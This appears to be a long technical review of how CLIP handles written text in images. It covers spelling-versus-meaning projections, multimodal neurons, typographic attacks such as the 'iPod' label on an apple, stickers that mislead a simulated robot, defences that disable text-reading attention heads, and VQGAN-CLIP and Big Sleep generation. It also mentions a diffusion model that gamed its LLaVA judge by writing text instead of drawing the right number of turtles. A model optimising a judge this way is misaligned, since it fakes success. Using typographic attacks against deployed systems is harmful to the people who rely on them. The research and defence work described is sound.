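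A larger model, trained on the 107 million pairs left after removing every picture with detected text, gave the rendered words a mean cosine of only 0.163. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, but OpenAI's training set was almost four times larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from removing those pictures.

### Separating spelling from seeing

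The data explain why CLIP gives high scores to pictures that spell out the prompt, but not whether its embeddings separate a written word from the thing it names. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested this with the image encoder alone by matching photographs to pictures of written class names. A photograph of a playground, for example, should be closest to a picture of the word "playground" on a white background. The right word came first for 15.6% of photographs of places and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with under 0.3% by chance. The image encoder therefore links written words to what they mean, though much less reliably than the two encoders do together.

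The encoder also captures the spelling of meaningless strings. Given a picture of a random string such as "vfnpcd", CLIP picked the same string from 20,000 typed ones 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real words. CLIP's training data probably didn't include most of the random strings, so CLIP must have learned something about letters as well as whole words.

Materzyńska and colleagues then looked for parts of the embedding that hold one kind of information without the other. They multiplied the embeddings of both picture and prompt by a learned matrix $W$ and compared the results:

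$$\cos\big(W f(x),\; W g(p)\big)$$

The matrix has fewer rows than the embedding has dimensions, so it discards some directions. They trained it on ImageNet photographs with words or random strings printed over them, leaving CLIP itself unchanged. One version, "forget to spell", brought the embedding of each overprinted photograph closer to those of the original photograph and its label, and moved it away from that of the printed word. "Learn to spell" did the opposite. "Forget to spell" kept 256 of the 512 dimensions, while "learn to spell" worked best with 64. An extra loss term kept the rows nearly at right angles to each other, so that the projection would distort the remaining space as little as possible.

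With "forget to spell", CLIP picked the correct string for a picture of a real word 1.4% of the time, down from 76.3%. Its accuracy rose from 33.0% to 40.6% on overprinted ImageNet photographs, and from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 real photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, like the well-known apple labelled "iPod". Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, so the discarded directions also held some information about objects.

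Materzyńska and colleagues used VQGAN to make pictures for 1,000 real words and 1,000 nonsense strings, first with the plain CLIP score and then with each projection. They counted a picture as containing text if recognition software found a word that covered more than 10% of the picture and shared at least two letters with the prompt. The "learn to spell" projection raised the share of pictures containing text by about 25 percentage points over plain CLIP. The "forget to spell" projection brought it close to zero, which implies a rate of roughly 30% for plain CLIP.

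For prompts such as "peas" and "police", plain CLIP produced both the thing and the letters, while "forget to spell" produced the thing without the letters. Plain CLIP produced more text for nonsense prompts, probably because there was nothing else to show. "Forget to spell" still gave these pictures a texture like writing, though it looked less like the Latin alphabet. A version trained without the right-angle term also removed the text, but only because every picture became the same red pattern.

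These results show that searches with VQGAN can write text, although the 2022 version of *CLIPDraw* says that searches with BigGAN and VQGAN cannot. Diffusion models, which are stronger generators, can also write text. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one trained to produce a given number of animals, with the vision-language model LLaVA as the judge. It wrote "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles instead of getting the number right.

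### Wrong about the object or right about the caption

The rendered text may show that CLIP is wrong about the object. Someone who asks for a third eye wants to see an eye, not the words "third eye". The projections worked, which suggests that the error is avoidable. CLIP's embeddings largely separate spelling from appearance, but the score adds the two together, so a word can make up for a missing object. As with attribute binding, the embedding contains a distinction that the score doesn't reflect.

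The other reading is that CLIP is correctly answering a different question. Its training loss is smallest when, for every picture and caption,

$$s\,(x\cdot u) = \log\frac{P(\text{caption}\mid\text{picture})}{P(\text{caption})} + \text{constant}$$

where $s$ is the scale, about 100 after training. For a fixed prompt, $P(\text{caption})$ is the same for every picture. An ideal CLIP would therefore give its highest score to the picture most likely to carry the prompt as its caption, whether or not it shows what the prompt describes. On the web, a picture with "third eye" printed on it is a very good candidate. If the formula held exactly, the drop of 0.035 that Lin and colleagues measured would mean that the repeated words made a caption about 32 times as probable. Their retrained models fit this reading as well, since CLIP stopped rewarding written words so strongly once such words no longer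 predicted the caption.

The second reading explains legible words better than the first, because it predicts when they will appear. That doesn't mean the user wanted them, and if people are judging the drawing, the word "raccoon" written above a drawn raccoon is still a concept error. The second reading also doesn't justify everything in these pictures, such as half-formed letters scattered among coloured strokes. The formula describes an ideal model on the kinds of pictures in its training set, and few captioned pictures on the web look like that.

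The joggers are harder to defend in this way, because a photograph of hamburgers with two joggers behind them is probably less likely to have the caption "Fast Food" than a photograph of hamburgers alone. Their presence in an optimized drawing suggests that they raised the score. If they did, CLIP scored the drawing higher for matching the word "fast", even though joggers don't fit the phrase "fast food".

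## An apple labelled iPod and the circuits that read text

Written words in a photograph can also change how CLIP classifies it. OpenAI showed this in March 2021, in a study of what single neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to. A neuron is one unit in a layer of the network, and it outputs a number that rises when the picture contains what it responds to.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

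In 2005, neuroscientists described cells in the human brain that fired for one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or the written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports similar neurons in CLIP. The best-known one, in the ResNet version RN50x4, responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to a picture of the word "spider". By contrast, a neuron in an older vision network responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them or to text.

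The team studied neurons with feature visualization, which is the usual search with a neuron's output in place of the CLIP score. They also looked through a large collection of pictures for those that made a neuron respond most, and rendered English words as pictures to see which produced the strongest response. They first found the Spider-Man neuron through the collected pictures, so its discovery did not depend on feature visualization.

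The search found things that nobody had thought to look for. When the team optimized an image for a neuron that responds to South Africa, the image contained the text "Imbewu", which they then learned was the title of a South African television drama. The search used only CLIP's image encoder and no prompt, so an optimized image can contain text even when the text encoder plays no part.

A neuron that responds to many kinds of picture is hard to visualize. The search tends to draw them all at once, which makes no sense to a viewer, or to draw only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered it towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text, by maximizing

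$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the output of an earlier layer for the picture $x$, and $f$ computes the neuron's output from it. The weights $w$ belong to a small classifier that separates pictures of the theme from ordinary ones, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The second term rewards features of the theme, but features that don't affect the neuron add little to it because the gradient $\nabla f$ is close to zero for them. A picture made with the text theme can show which words activate a neuron, but not that the neuron responds more strongly to words than to objects, because the researchers chose the theme.

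To check how specific one neuron was, Goh and colleagues sorted about 650 pictures by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated it. Over 90% of the pictures that drove its activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Donald Trump. It responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with Trump, such as Mike Pence. They compare such neurons to topics, which cover whatever tends to occur together, and warn against reading too much into the term "concept neurons".

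Single neurons also don't account for everything CLIP can recognise. OpenAI's blog post on the same work reports that CLIP could often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, but the team found no neuron for the city.

### Objects with the wrong label

If one neuron responds to both a thing and its name, writing the name on a picture should have some of the same effect as adding the thing. The team tested this with *typographic attacks*, which add written words to a scene so that a model classifies it by the words instead of the object. They stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in this answer than it had been about the unlabelled apple.

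They also printed words onto photographs, repeating each word eight times. CLIP assigned a photograph of a meerkat with the word "iPod" a probability of 95.5% for iPod and 0.2% for meerkat. Adding the word "pizza" to a photograph of a chihuahua cut the probability of chihuahua from 17.5% to 1.5% and raised the probability of pizza to 83.7%.

Goh and colleagues repeated this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the target class became the top prediction.

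| Target class | Printed text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The dollar signs work by activating a neuron for finance, which also responds to piggy banks. The success rates come from a linear classifier trained on the image encoder's output. It classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly before the attacks. Such a classifier is trained without the names of the classes, so the word "trash" must have made the encoder's output more like its output for photographs of waste containers, rather than matching the spelling of a label.

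The team searched for texts that would work, so these rates are not typical of arbitrary words. They found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons sensitive to particular text, and others by trying short class names.

A test from psychology gave a similar result. People are slower and make more mistakes when they have to name the colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "green" printed in red. CLIP had a very high error rate on the same task.

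### Stickers and pixel changes

In March 2021, Fort's *Pixels still beat text* tested whether a legible label protects a picture from the tiny pixel changes that made airplanes score as frogs. Fort pasted handwritten labels onto CIFAR-10 pictures. With the correct label, CLIP classified all 10,000 test pictures correctly, compared with 87.37% without labels. A wrong label typically changed the answer. For example, CLIP classified a dog with a sticker reading "BIRD" as a bird.

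Fort then made pixel changes too small to notice, and CLIP classified the labelled dog as a frog. The same method could produce any other class, and it worked just as easily on pictures with a correct label. When Fort alternated new stickers with further pixel changes, the classification followed whichever came last.

Fort also restricted which pixels the attack could change. In one example, CLIP classified a bird with a sticker reading "DEER" as an automobile with 98% probability when the attack could change every pixel, and with 96% when it could change everything except the sticker. When it could change only the sticker, the attack often failed. In one such case, the true class, bird, regained some probability, which suggests that the changes had made the sticker harder to read. The attack may have failed in these cases because the sticker was small and left few pixel values to adjust.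 Apart from the accuracy with correct labels, all of these results are single examples.

Unlike CLIPDraw, searches over raw pixels mostly don't produce writing. The experiment suggests that this is because they can raise CLIP's score more easily by changing every pixel slightly than by drawing letters.

### How large the effect is

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, tested the effect on photographs that nobody had selected for being easy to attack. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases. The team also made a copy of each photograph with only the writing coloured over. They compared each picture's embedding with a caption for the object and a caption for the word. Across 99 models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points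 lower when the writing was visible. Words added by computer had a similar effect to the handwriting.

| Model | Accuracy with the writing covered | Accuracy with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |

OpenAI's two models scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two captions, so they picked the word more often than the object. They also did much worse than the average model.

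Training data makes a large difference even when the architecture stays the same. A ViT-B/16 trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection, got 88.7% right with the word visible. The same architecture trained on a version of the collection filtered by CLIP score got 71.2%. This fits the suspicion that CLIP, when used as a filter, keeps too many pictures whose captions repeat the text in the image. The comparison is not conclusive, because the unfiltered model may also have learned less of everything, including reading.

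Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, studied what could happen if a household robot relied on CLIP's score. They added CLIP to a simulated robot that doesn't normally use it. The robot treated an object as its target if the object's cosine with the target's name exceeded 0.28. Real targets scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker with the target's name on it scored in the same range as the target, so no threshold could exclude the sticker and keep the target.

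With a sticker present, the robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). These were the only trials out of 1,199 in which the robot at least carried the right object to its destination when there was no sticker. The result applies to a design that gives CLIP the final decision, and it is not an estimate of how often existing robots would fail.

### Whether CLIP registers the apple

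In issue 142 of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly publication on AI alignment research, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah warned against concluding from the apple that "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod". He pointed out that CLIP had to complete a caption with one class name from a fixed list, and no name on the list described an apple with a paper label reading "iPod". CLIP might register both the apple and the paper and still give "iPod" as the best single answer.

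The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the problem had already been solved, and that reading the label was a strength of CLIP. Branwen cited Radford and colleagues' advice to put class names in a phrase such as "A photograph of a" and to average over several wordings, and linked to demonstrations on Twitter and YouTube. Shah then agreed that better prompts greatly reduced the errors, and took this as evidence that CLIP registers an apple with a piece of paper on it.

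Several later results support the view that CLIP's image encoder registers both the object and the written word. The LLaVA models use OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336 as their image encoder. When Westerhoff and colleagues tested that encoder with captions, it picked the object in 33.9% of the photographs with a visible word. The largest LLaVA model they tested picked the object in 84.9%, so the information about the object was still available to the model. However, LLaVA receives the vectors for all the patches, while the CLIP score depends only on the summary vector.

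The projections by Materzyńska and colleagues are better evidence about the embedding, because they recovered many of the mislabelled objects from it without changing CLIP. OpenAI later tested the same point by using DALL-E 2 to turn the embeddings of labelled apples back into pictures.

The claim about prompts is weaker. Westerhoff and colleagues used Radford and colleagues' own prompt phrases, and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 still labelled the image by the word rather than the object in about 60% of cases. The linear classifier in OpenAI's study used no prompts, and written words also caused it to misclassify images.

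Even a prompt trained to make CLIP less sensitive to text in the picture helps only partly. Defense-Prefix, a method from 2023, learns an artificial word to put before every class name. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested it with an OpenCLIP ViT-L on three collections of photographs with misleading labels. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 62.2% on RTA-100, from 50.6% to 82.8% on the photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues, and from 61.8% to 71.8% on PAINT.

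One remedy is to add a caption such as "an apple with a label that says iPod" to the list. It would probably score well because it mentions everything in the picture. But CLIP is poor at matching properties to objects, so "an iPod with a label that says apple" might score about the same. A high score for the full description would show that CLIP detects an apple and the word "iPod", but not which of them it detects as the label. The added caption also doesn't help someone who only wants to know whether the picture shows an apple or an iPod.

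### Attention heads that carry text

Hufe and colleagues traced how a written word gets into the embedding of a Vision Transformer. Each layer of such a network contains several *attention heads*. A head gives every patch of the picture a weight, mixes information from the patches according to these weights, and adds the result to the summary vector:

$$h^{\ell+1} = z^{\ell} + \sum_{i} H_{i,\ell}(z^{\ell})$$

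Here $z^{\ell}$ is the summary vector in layer $\ell$ before the heads act, $H_{i,\ell}$ is what head $i$ adds, and $h^{\ell+1}$ is the summary vector that goes on to the next layer. Since the contributions are added, a researcher can remove one head's contribution and leave the others in place.

The team printed misleading words on ImageNet photographs. At each layer, they trained two linear classifiers on the summary vector, one to identify the word and one to identify the object. The object became gradually easier to identify with each layer. The word was hard to identify in the early layers, then became much easier in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the word classifier was over 99% accurate in every model they tested, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG.

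To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the image patches went to the text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, gave the text an unusually large share. The word became easy to identify only after the layers containing these heads.

The head with the highest value in ViT-B also responded to some ordinary ImageNet photographs. The team found that these contained watermarks, copyright notices and other incidental text.

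A head that attends strongly to the bottom of a picture might do so whatever that area contains, so its attention doesn't prove that it reads. The team therefore changed how much the selected heads drew on the patches. Typographic attacks became less effective when the heads drew on the patches less and more effective when they drew on them more, which shows that the heads help to cause the errors.

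### Switching the heads off

Hufe and colleagues used this finding to build a defence called Dyslexify, which goes through the heads in order of their attention to text. It removes a head's contribution to the summary vector if doing so improves accuracy on photographs with misleading words. Otherwise, it skips the head. It stops when accuracy on ordinary photographs has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten skips in a row. It removes at most 10.1% of the heads.

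The defence improved accuracy by 9 to 31 points on real photographs with misleading labels, and by up to 22 points on ImageNet photographs with printed words. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by less than a point, and the largest drop on any ordinary collection was 1.7 points, on aircraft. Dyslexify doesn't retrain CLIP, but it needs labelled photographs to test each head.

Attention alone is an imperfect guide, since a head can attend to text without passing on anything specific to it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, published in July, look at what the head passes on as well. Let $A_j$ be the weight a head gives to patch $j$, $v_j$ the information it takes from that patch, and $u$ a random direction. The head's output along $u$ is $F=\sum_k A_k\,(v_k\cdot u)$, and its slope with respect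 to $s_j$, the raw attention score from which $A_j$ is computed, is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(v_j\cdot u - F)$$

In a made-up example, a head divides its attention equally between a patch with text and a patch without. If $v_j\cdot u$ is 2 for the text and 0 for the other patch, then $F$ is 1 and the slope for the text is 0.5. If $v_j\cdot u$ is 2 for both patches, the slope is 0 for both. Half of the attention still goes to the text, but the text contributes no more than the other patch does.

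The method averages the positive slopes over many random directions, then compares the averages for patches with text to those for other patches. It flags the heads in the last fifth of the network that stand out from the rest of their layer and makes them ignore the image patches. This takes 1,280 unlabelled photographs with added text and less than a minute on one graphics processor. Across five OpenCLIP models and four collections, accuracy under attack rose by 8 to 36 points, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than one point.

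In November, the same group published a second method in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). It replaces the random directions with learned ones. For each layer, they train a *sparse dictionary*, which describes every head's output as a combination of a few entries from a long list. This requires training but leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged.

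Some entries respond to similar pictures, such as pictures of Siamese cats, while others respond to pictures that share only similar lettering. The method takes the pictures that activate an entry most and averages the cosine similarity between their embeddings. It classifies heads as text-reading if their average is low for their layer, so this version doesn't need labels or pictures with added text.

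The largest gain was 46.9 percentage points, for one model (ViT-H/14) on one collection. The abstract reports a loss of up to 1% of accuracy on ordinary photographs, which is an average over the five models. The largest model, ViT-bigG/14, lost 3.3 points. An adaptive version, which switches a head off only if its output is unusually large compared with its output for pictures without text, reduced the loss to 0.4 points.

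The two papers used the same five models, so their averages are roughly comparable:

| Defence | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | RTA-100 | ImageNet photographs with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| July method | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| November method | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| November method, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |

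The learned dictionary protects no better than random directions in these tests. Its advantages are that it can work without added text and that people can inspect its entries. All three methods that switch off heads do better on average than the trained prompt, which further suggests that the error arises mainly in the image encoder.

The choice of heads matters. When Liu and colleagues switched off the same number of late-layer heads at random, average accuracy under attack fell in three of the five models, and average accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 4 to 12 points, depending on the model.

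They also found nearly the same heads in ViT-B/16 when they used scrambled letter shapes instead of real words, and similar heads in ViT-H/14. The heads seem to respond to anything that looks like writing, even if it is illegible. This might explain why half-formed letters appear in pictures optimized against CLIP, but neither paper tested it.

These defences were developed on OpenCLIP models, but OpenAI's own models are much more vulnerable. Switching off text-reading heads should also make CLIP worse at reading text that matters, such as street signs, and Liu and colleagues leave measuring that loss to future work.

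The benefit is small in chat models, which use the patch vectors directly. The July method raised average accuracy on questions about attacked pictures by 1 to 1.7 points in Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models, and barely changed it in InternVL3.5. In the November tests, switching off random heads did about as well as switching off the selected ones, except on the hardest questions.

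## Big Sleep and VQGAN-CLIP search inside an image generator

Many of the pictures that drew artists to CLIP came from searches over the latents of a trained generator. A couple of weeks after CLIP's release in January 2021, Ryan Murdock published the code for Big Sleep, which uses CLIP to steer BigGAN. According to *Alien Dreams*, the name alludes to DeepDream and to a film noir. That spring, Murdock and Katherine Crowson each combined CLIP with VQGAN, a generator released the previous December. Crowson's version became public in April. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works and reports that commercial websites had by then used it more than 10 million times.

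BigGAN and VQGAN restrict the search in different ways, so a fault that appears with only one of them probably comes from that generator. CLIP's score or the search is a more likely source if the fault appears with both.

### What each generator can draw

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained BigGAN against a second network, the discriminator, which learned to tell BigGAN's pictures from real photographs. The noise vector in BigGAN's latent has 120 to 160 random numbers, depending on picture size. BigGAN learned the class vectors during training. Every stage of the network, from coarse shapes to fine detail, receives the class vector and a share of the random numbers.

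The latent therefore describes the picture as a whole, which helps keep the parts consistent. But BigGAN draws some subjects much better than others. Brock and colleagues found that it did well on dogs, which are common in ImageNet and differ mostly in texture. It did worse on crowds, which are rarer and have more large-scale structure.

Big Sleep's search can adjust the class vector as well as the random numbers, so it isn't limited to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, asked it for "a giraffe in the Great British Bakeoff". ImageNet has no class for giraffes or the television show, but the image had a brick building, trees, heaps of giraffe-spotted dough and a muffin-shaped object with a long spotted neck.

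*Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) introduced VQGAN, whose encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors, usually 16 by 16. VQGAN replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, typically of 1,024 entries, and a decoder turns the grid back into a picture. During training, a discriminator scored patches instead of the whole picture, which pushed the decoder towards convincing local detail. A separate transformer learned which codebook entries tend to occur together across a picture.

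VQGAN-CLIP uses the encoder, codebook and decoder but not the transformer. The grid can hold $1{,}024^{256}$ combinations, or about $10^{770}$, and without the transformer nothing in VQGAN favours the ones that form a sensible scene. *Efficient-VQGAN* (2023) reports that changing a few grid entries affects only nearby parts of the picture. VQGAN therefore constrains texture much more than layout, so the search has to get the layout from CLIP. *CLIP Art*, an article on these tools, reports that BigGAN pictures tend to look impressionist and VQGAN pictures more abstract and cubist. VQGAN's weaker constraint on layout may be the reason.

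### One run of VQGAN-CLIP

A run starts from random pixels or from a photograph the user wants to edit. The encoder turns this picture into a latent $Z$. In each round, the program replaces the vectors in $Z$ with their nearest codebook entries and decodes the result. This replacement has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a vector usually leaves its nearest entry the same. The program therefore copies the gradient across this step as if the replacement had not happened.

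Next, the program takes many random crops of the picture. It flips some of them, shifts, rotates or rescales them, distorts their perspective, changes their colours and adds noise. CLIP computes an embedding $x_k$ for each of the $K$ copies. The program compares these with the prompt's embedding $u$ using the *squared spherical distance*, the square of the angle between them:

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\arccos(x_k\cdot u)^2$$

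A smaller angle means a larger cosine, so for a single copy this loss ranks pictures in the same order as the CLIP score. When the loss is averaged over copies, those that match poorly count slightly more, because the same small rise in cosine lowers the loss about 10% more for a copy with a cosine of 0.2 than for one with a cosine of 0.4.

The full loss adds a penalty on the $N$ values of the latent:

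$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i^2$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Crowson and colleagues reduced $\alpha$ during a run. The penalty's gradient, $2\alpha Z_i/N$, pushes each value $Z_i$ towards zero. A value can stay large only if CLIP's gradient pushes equally hard the other way, so values that hardly affect the score shrink.

The Adam optimizer then updates the latent, basing the step for each value on that value's recent gradients, with a learning rate of 0.15. The picture after 400 rounds is the result. The 400 rounds take about three minutes on a V100 graphics processor.

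### What the penalty and augmentations remove

Crowson and colleagues report that VQGAN without these constraints tends to produce unstructured pictures. Augmentations made the pictures more coherent overall but often left patches of unwanted texture. Judging by the formula, the penalty seems to help with these patches because it acts even where the CLIP loss has little influence. If a patch of sky barely affects the score, the CLIP loss does little to clean it up, but the penalty still moves its values towards zero. In four example prompts, including "a forest rendered in the Unreal Engine", pictures made with the penalty had finer detail than those made without it, which looked muddled.

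The team also compared pictures made with no augmentation, with one kind, and with all kinds together. Shifts, rotations and scaling reduced clutter and unwanted duplicates. Perspective distortions made the three-dimensional geometry more consistent, and noise separated the foreground from the background. These conclusions come from looking at a few example pictures, without measurements.

Cropping may encourage duplicates. The program compares every crop with the whole prompt, so a crop that misses the subject scores poorly. In a made-up example, crops showing a castle score 0.35 and crops without one score 0.15. If one castle appears in half of the crops, the average is 0.25. Adding a second castle that appears in the other half raises the average to 0.35. Crowson and colleagues recognised that a crop can cut out an important object, but saw no problems from this in practice.

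If this explanation is right, some repeated objects come from how the search uses CLIP, even if CLIP would score the whole picture higher with one castle. But CLIP's embedding also records the number of objects poorly, so a second castle may not lower the score for the whole picture. Scoring uncropped pictures with one castle and with several would help separate the two causes.

### Words that change the style

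In May 2021, a member of the online community EleutherAI found that adding "rendered in unreal engine", a reference to software for making video games, to a prompt made VQGAN-CLIP's pictures look much more realistic. On 31 May, Aran Komatsuzaki (2021) reported on Twitter that people were already calling this the "unreal engine trick". Other users added "trending on artstation", which refers to ArtStation, a website where professional artists show their work. *Alien Dreams* suggests that CLIP's training data contained many game pictures with "rendered in Unreal Engine" in their captions, so the phrase steers the search towards that look.

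This fits the view that CLIP models which caption a picture is likely to have. A caption such as "a car driving down a desert road in monument valley" can accompany a snapshot, a child's drawing or a professional photograph, so matching it does little to make the picture attractive. When Shane used that caption as a prompt in *Generating images from an internet grab bag*, VQGAN-CLIP produced a confusing, brick-textured slope with cars like old flip phones. Adding "dramatic atmospheric ultra high definition free desktop wallpaper" produced a clear aerial view of a red landscape with a rock tower and streams of mist, but the road was still a twisted ribbon and the cars were shiny lumps.

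Shane concluded that the program had rated the first picture as the better match until the prompt changed. But the search may instead have failed to find the second picture with the original prompt. Shane doesn't report how the two pictures scored for that prompt. If the second scored higher, CLIP would have ranked them correctly from the start, and the extra words would only have helped the search find the better one.

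Names give clearer evidence that CLIP learned web labels. *Generative Search Engines* (Colton, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a study of Big Sleep that Murdock co-authored, reports that the prompt "Simon Colton" produced superheroes. Another person of that name has an online presence that includes pictures of superheroes. When Shane asked VQGAN-CLIP for a toaster made of chrome, the colours of the Google Chrome logo appeared in the toaster's reflections.

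CLIP's grasp of style also shows up in a test that doesn't use its own scores. Crowson and colleagues made six pictures from prompts that named an artist and looked each one up with Google's reverse image search. Every time, the most similar picture was a real painting by that artist.

They also found that style and subject can come from separate prompts. Adding the losses for "A watercolor painting" and "A baseball game" gave a picture much like the one for "A watercolor painting of a baseball game". CLIP's weakness at attribute binding matters less here because a style applies to the whole picture rather than to a particular object.

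Adding style words to a prompt did little to improve how objects were drawn. In *The art of asking nicely*, Shane gave VQGAN-CLIP the prompt "a herd of sheep grazing on a lush green hillside" with various additions. The plain prompt produced sheep embedded in the hillside. Adding "Award winning National Geographic Photography" produced attractive cliffs and trees, but the sheep looked like people crawling under green blankets. Asking for the style of Disney and adding both popular phrases produced richer colours and a soft-focus background, but the sheep looked like bundles of cloth. VQGAN could evidently draw better lighting and scenery when the prompt called for them, but none of these additions produced convincing sheep.

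### How often Big Sleep worked

Most of the pictures people posted online were selected from many attempts. Colton and colleagues tested Big Sleep more systematically, with 50 text prompts and 50 pairs of a prompt and a target picture. They made 25 pictures for each, with 300 search steps, and calculated the share they would be willing to show to others.

When the prompt asked for a subject in a well-known artist's style, about 20% of the images were good enough. The method did best with artists such as Picasso, because a jumbled picture can pass as cubism, and worse with more realistic painters such as Tamara de Lempicka. For imagined scenes, the average was about 5%. The figure was 25% for "A church in a desert" and 0% for "A palace with no windows". CLIP's embeddings may be unable to represent negation, but a single prompt is weak evidence of this. When the image also had to resemble a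 target picture, only about 2% were good enough.

These are the researchers' own judgements. A professional tattoo artist was more generous after looking at 2,000 pictures made for eight past commissions, with ten prompt wordings for each commission. On average, the artist immediately rejected 10 of every 25 pictures, mainly because they didn't match the prompt, and found some design inspiration in 3.4. The artist based one finished tattoo on a picture of a heart and kept its butterfly wing, which the prompt had not mentioned.

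Big Sleep averages the cosine over 128 random crops, and Colton and colleagues found that scoring only the whole picture did not work. For prompts about architecture, pictures with an average of at least 0.29 almost always had plenty of detail and matched the prompt, but only about 80% of them were coherent enough to use. In the rest, the buildings made no sense on close inspection. Real photographs with accurate captions often score no higher than 0.29, so CLIP's score seems to depend little on whether a building's parts fit together.

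### Stuck searches and merged subjects

Some of Big Sleep's failures come from BigGAN and from where the search starts. A random latent usually gives a dog or a bird, because ImageNet has so many of them, and Colton and colleagues found that many finished pictures still looked like one. To fix this, they tried 20 random latents and started from the one whose picture was closest to the prompt and furthest from "dog" and "bird". Shane's "Tyrannosaurus Rex with lasers" got ever finer texture but stayed a dog. Like FuseDream's dog that scored well as a cat, it shows that the search may gain little by changing one animal into another.

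Other runs collapsed. The images for "Spiderman delivering pizza" went from something like an emu to chaos, then to a crude Spider-Man with a slice of pizza, and finally to a blank white picture. AI Weirdness attributes such collapses to the search reaching extreme values of the latent. This is plausible because Brock and colleagues got their most convincing pictures when the random numbers in the latent were close to zero. VQGAN-CLIP is less prone to the problem because it always replaces the latent's vectors with codebook entries before decoding.

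A generator's limits don't explain every failure. The prompt "A golden retriever in the Great British Bakeoff" produced a distant tuft of golden hair, possibly with a nose, in an expanse of white. Yet golden retrievers are one of ImageNet's classes, and BigGAN draws dogs better than anything else.

Merged subjects, however, appear with both generators. In *curse your valentine with these candy*, Shane asked Big Sleep for "A candy heart that says Stank Love" and got what looked like a human heart in tight cellophane, with raised veins spelling "Stannk". The prompt "a heart" had produced shapes like organs, and "a candy" had produced a striped sweet in cellophane. Shane suspected that the search was matching "candy" and "heart" in as many senses as it could. Given the prompt "a toaster", VQGAN-CLIP drew one partly made of toast. CLIPDraw, which draws with strokes, had similarly added joggers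 to its picture for "Fast Food". The three methods restrict the picture in very different ways but all maximize CLIP's score, so the score is the most likely cause.

The search can also add words to a picture. Colton and colleagues' picture for "A galaxy funfair ride" contains the word "galaxy", and they say such additions are not uncommon. BigGAN limits how legible the words can be. Big Sleep produced a fairly readable "HOLE" on a candy heart, but its picture for "A candy heart with a message" was covered in illegible lines.

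### What the generator hides

*Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* (Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference a generator makes by comparing a search over pixels with a search over the latent of TiTok, which encodes a picture as 32 codes, each of which can affect the whole picture. Both searches started from randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and used CLIP to turn them into pictures of a given class. The paper checked the results with SigLIP, a second model that neither search used.

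The starting photographs had a mean CLIP score of 0.12 and a SigLIP score of −16.2. Searching over pixels raised the CLIP score to 0.59 but the SigLIP score only to −14.4. Searching with TiTok raised the CLIP score only to 0.36 but the SigLIP score to −0.3, so the generator made the pictures match their prompts much better as measured by SigLIP. CLIP itself was unchanged and still scored the results of the pixel search far higher, but TiTok cannot draw such images. BigGAN and VQGAN likewise keep the search away from the coloured dots and faint pixel patterns that CLIP wrongly scores highly.

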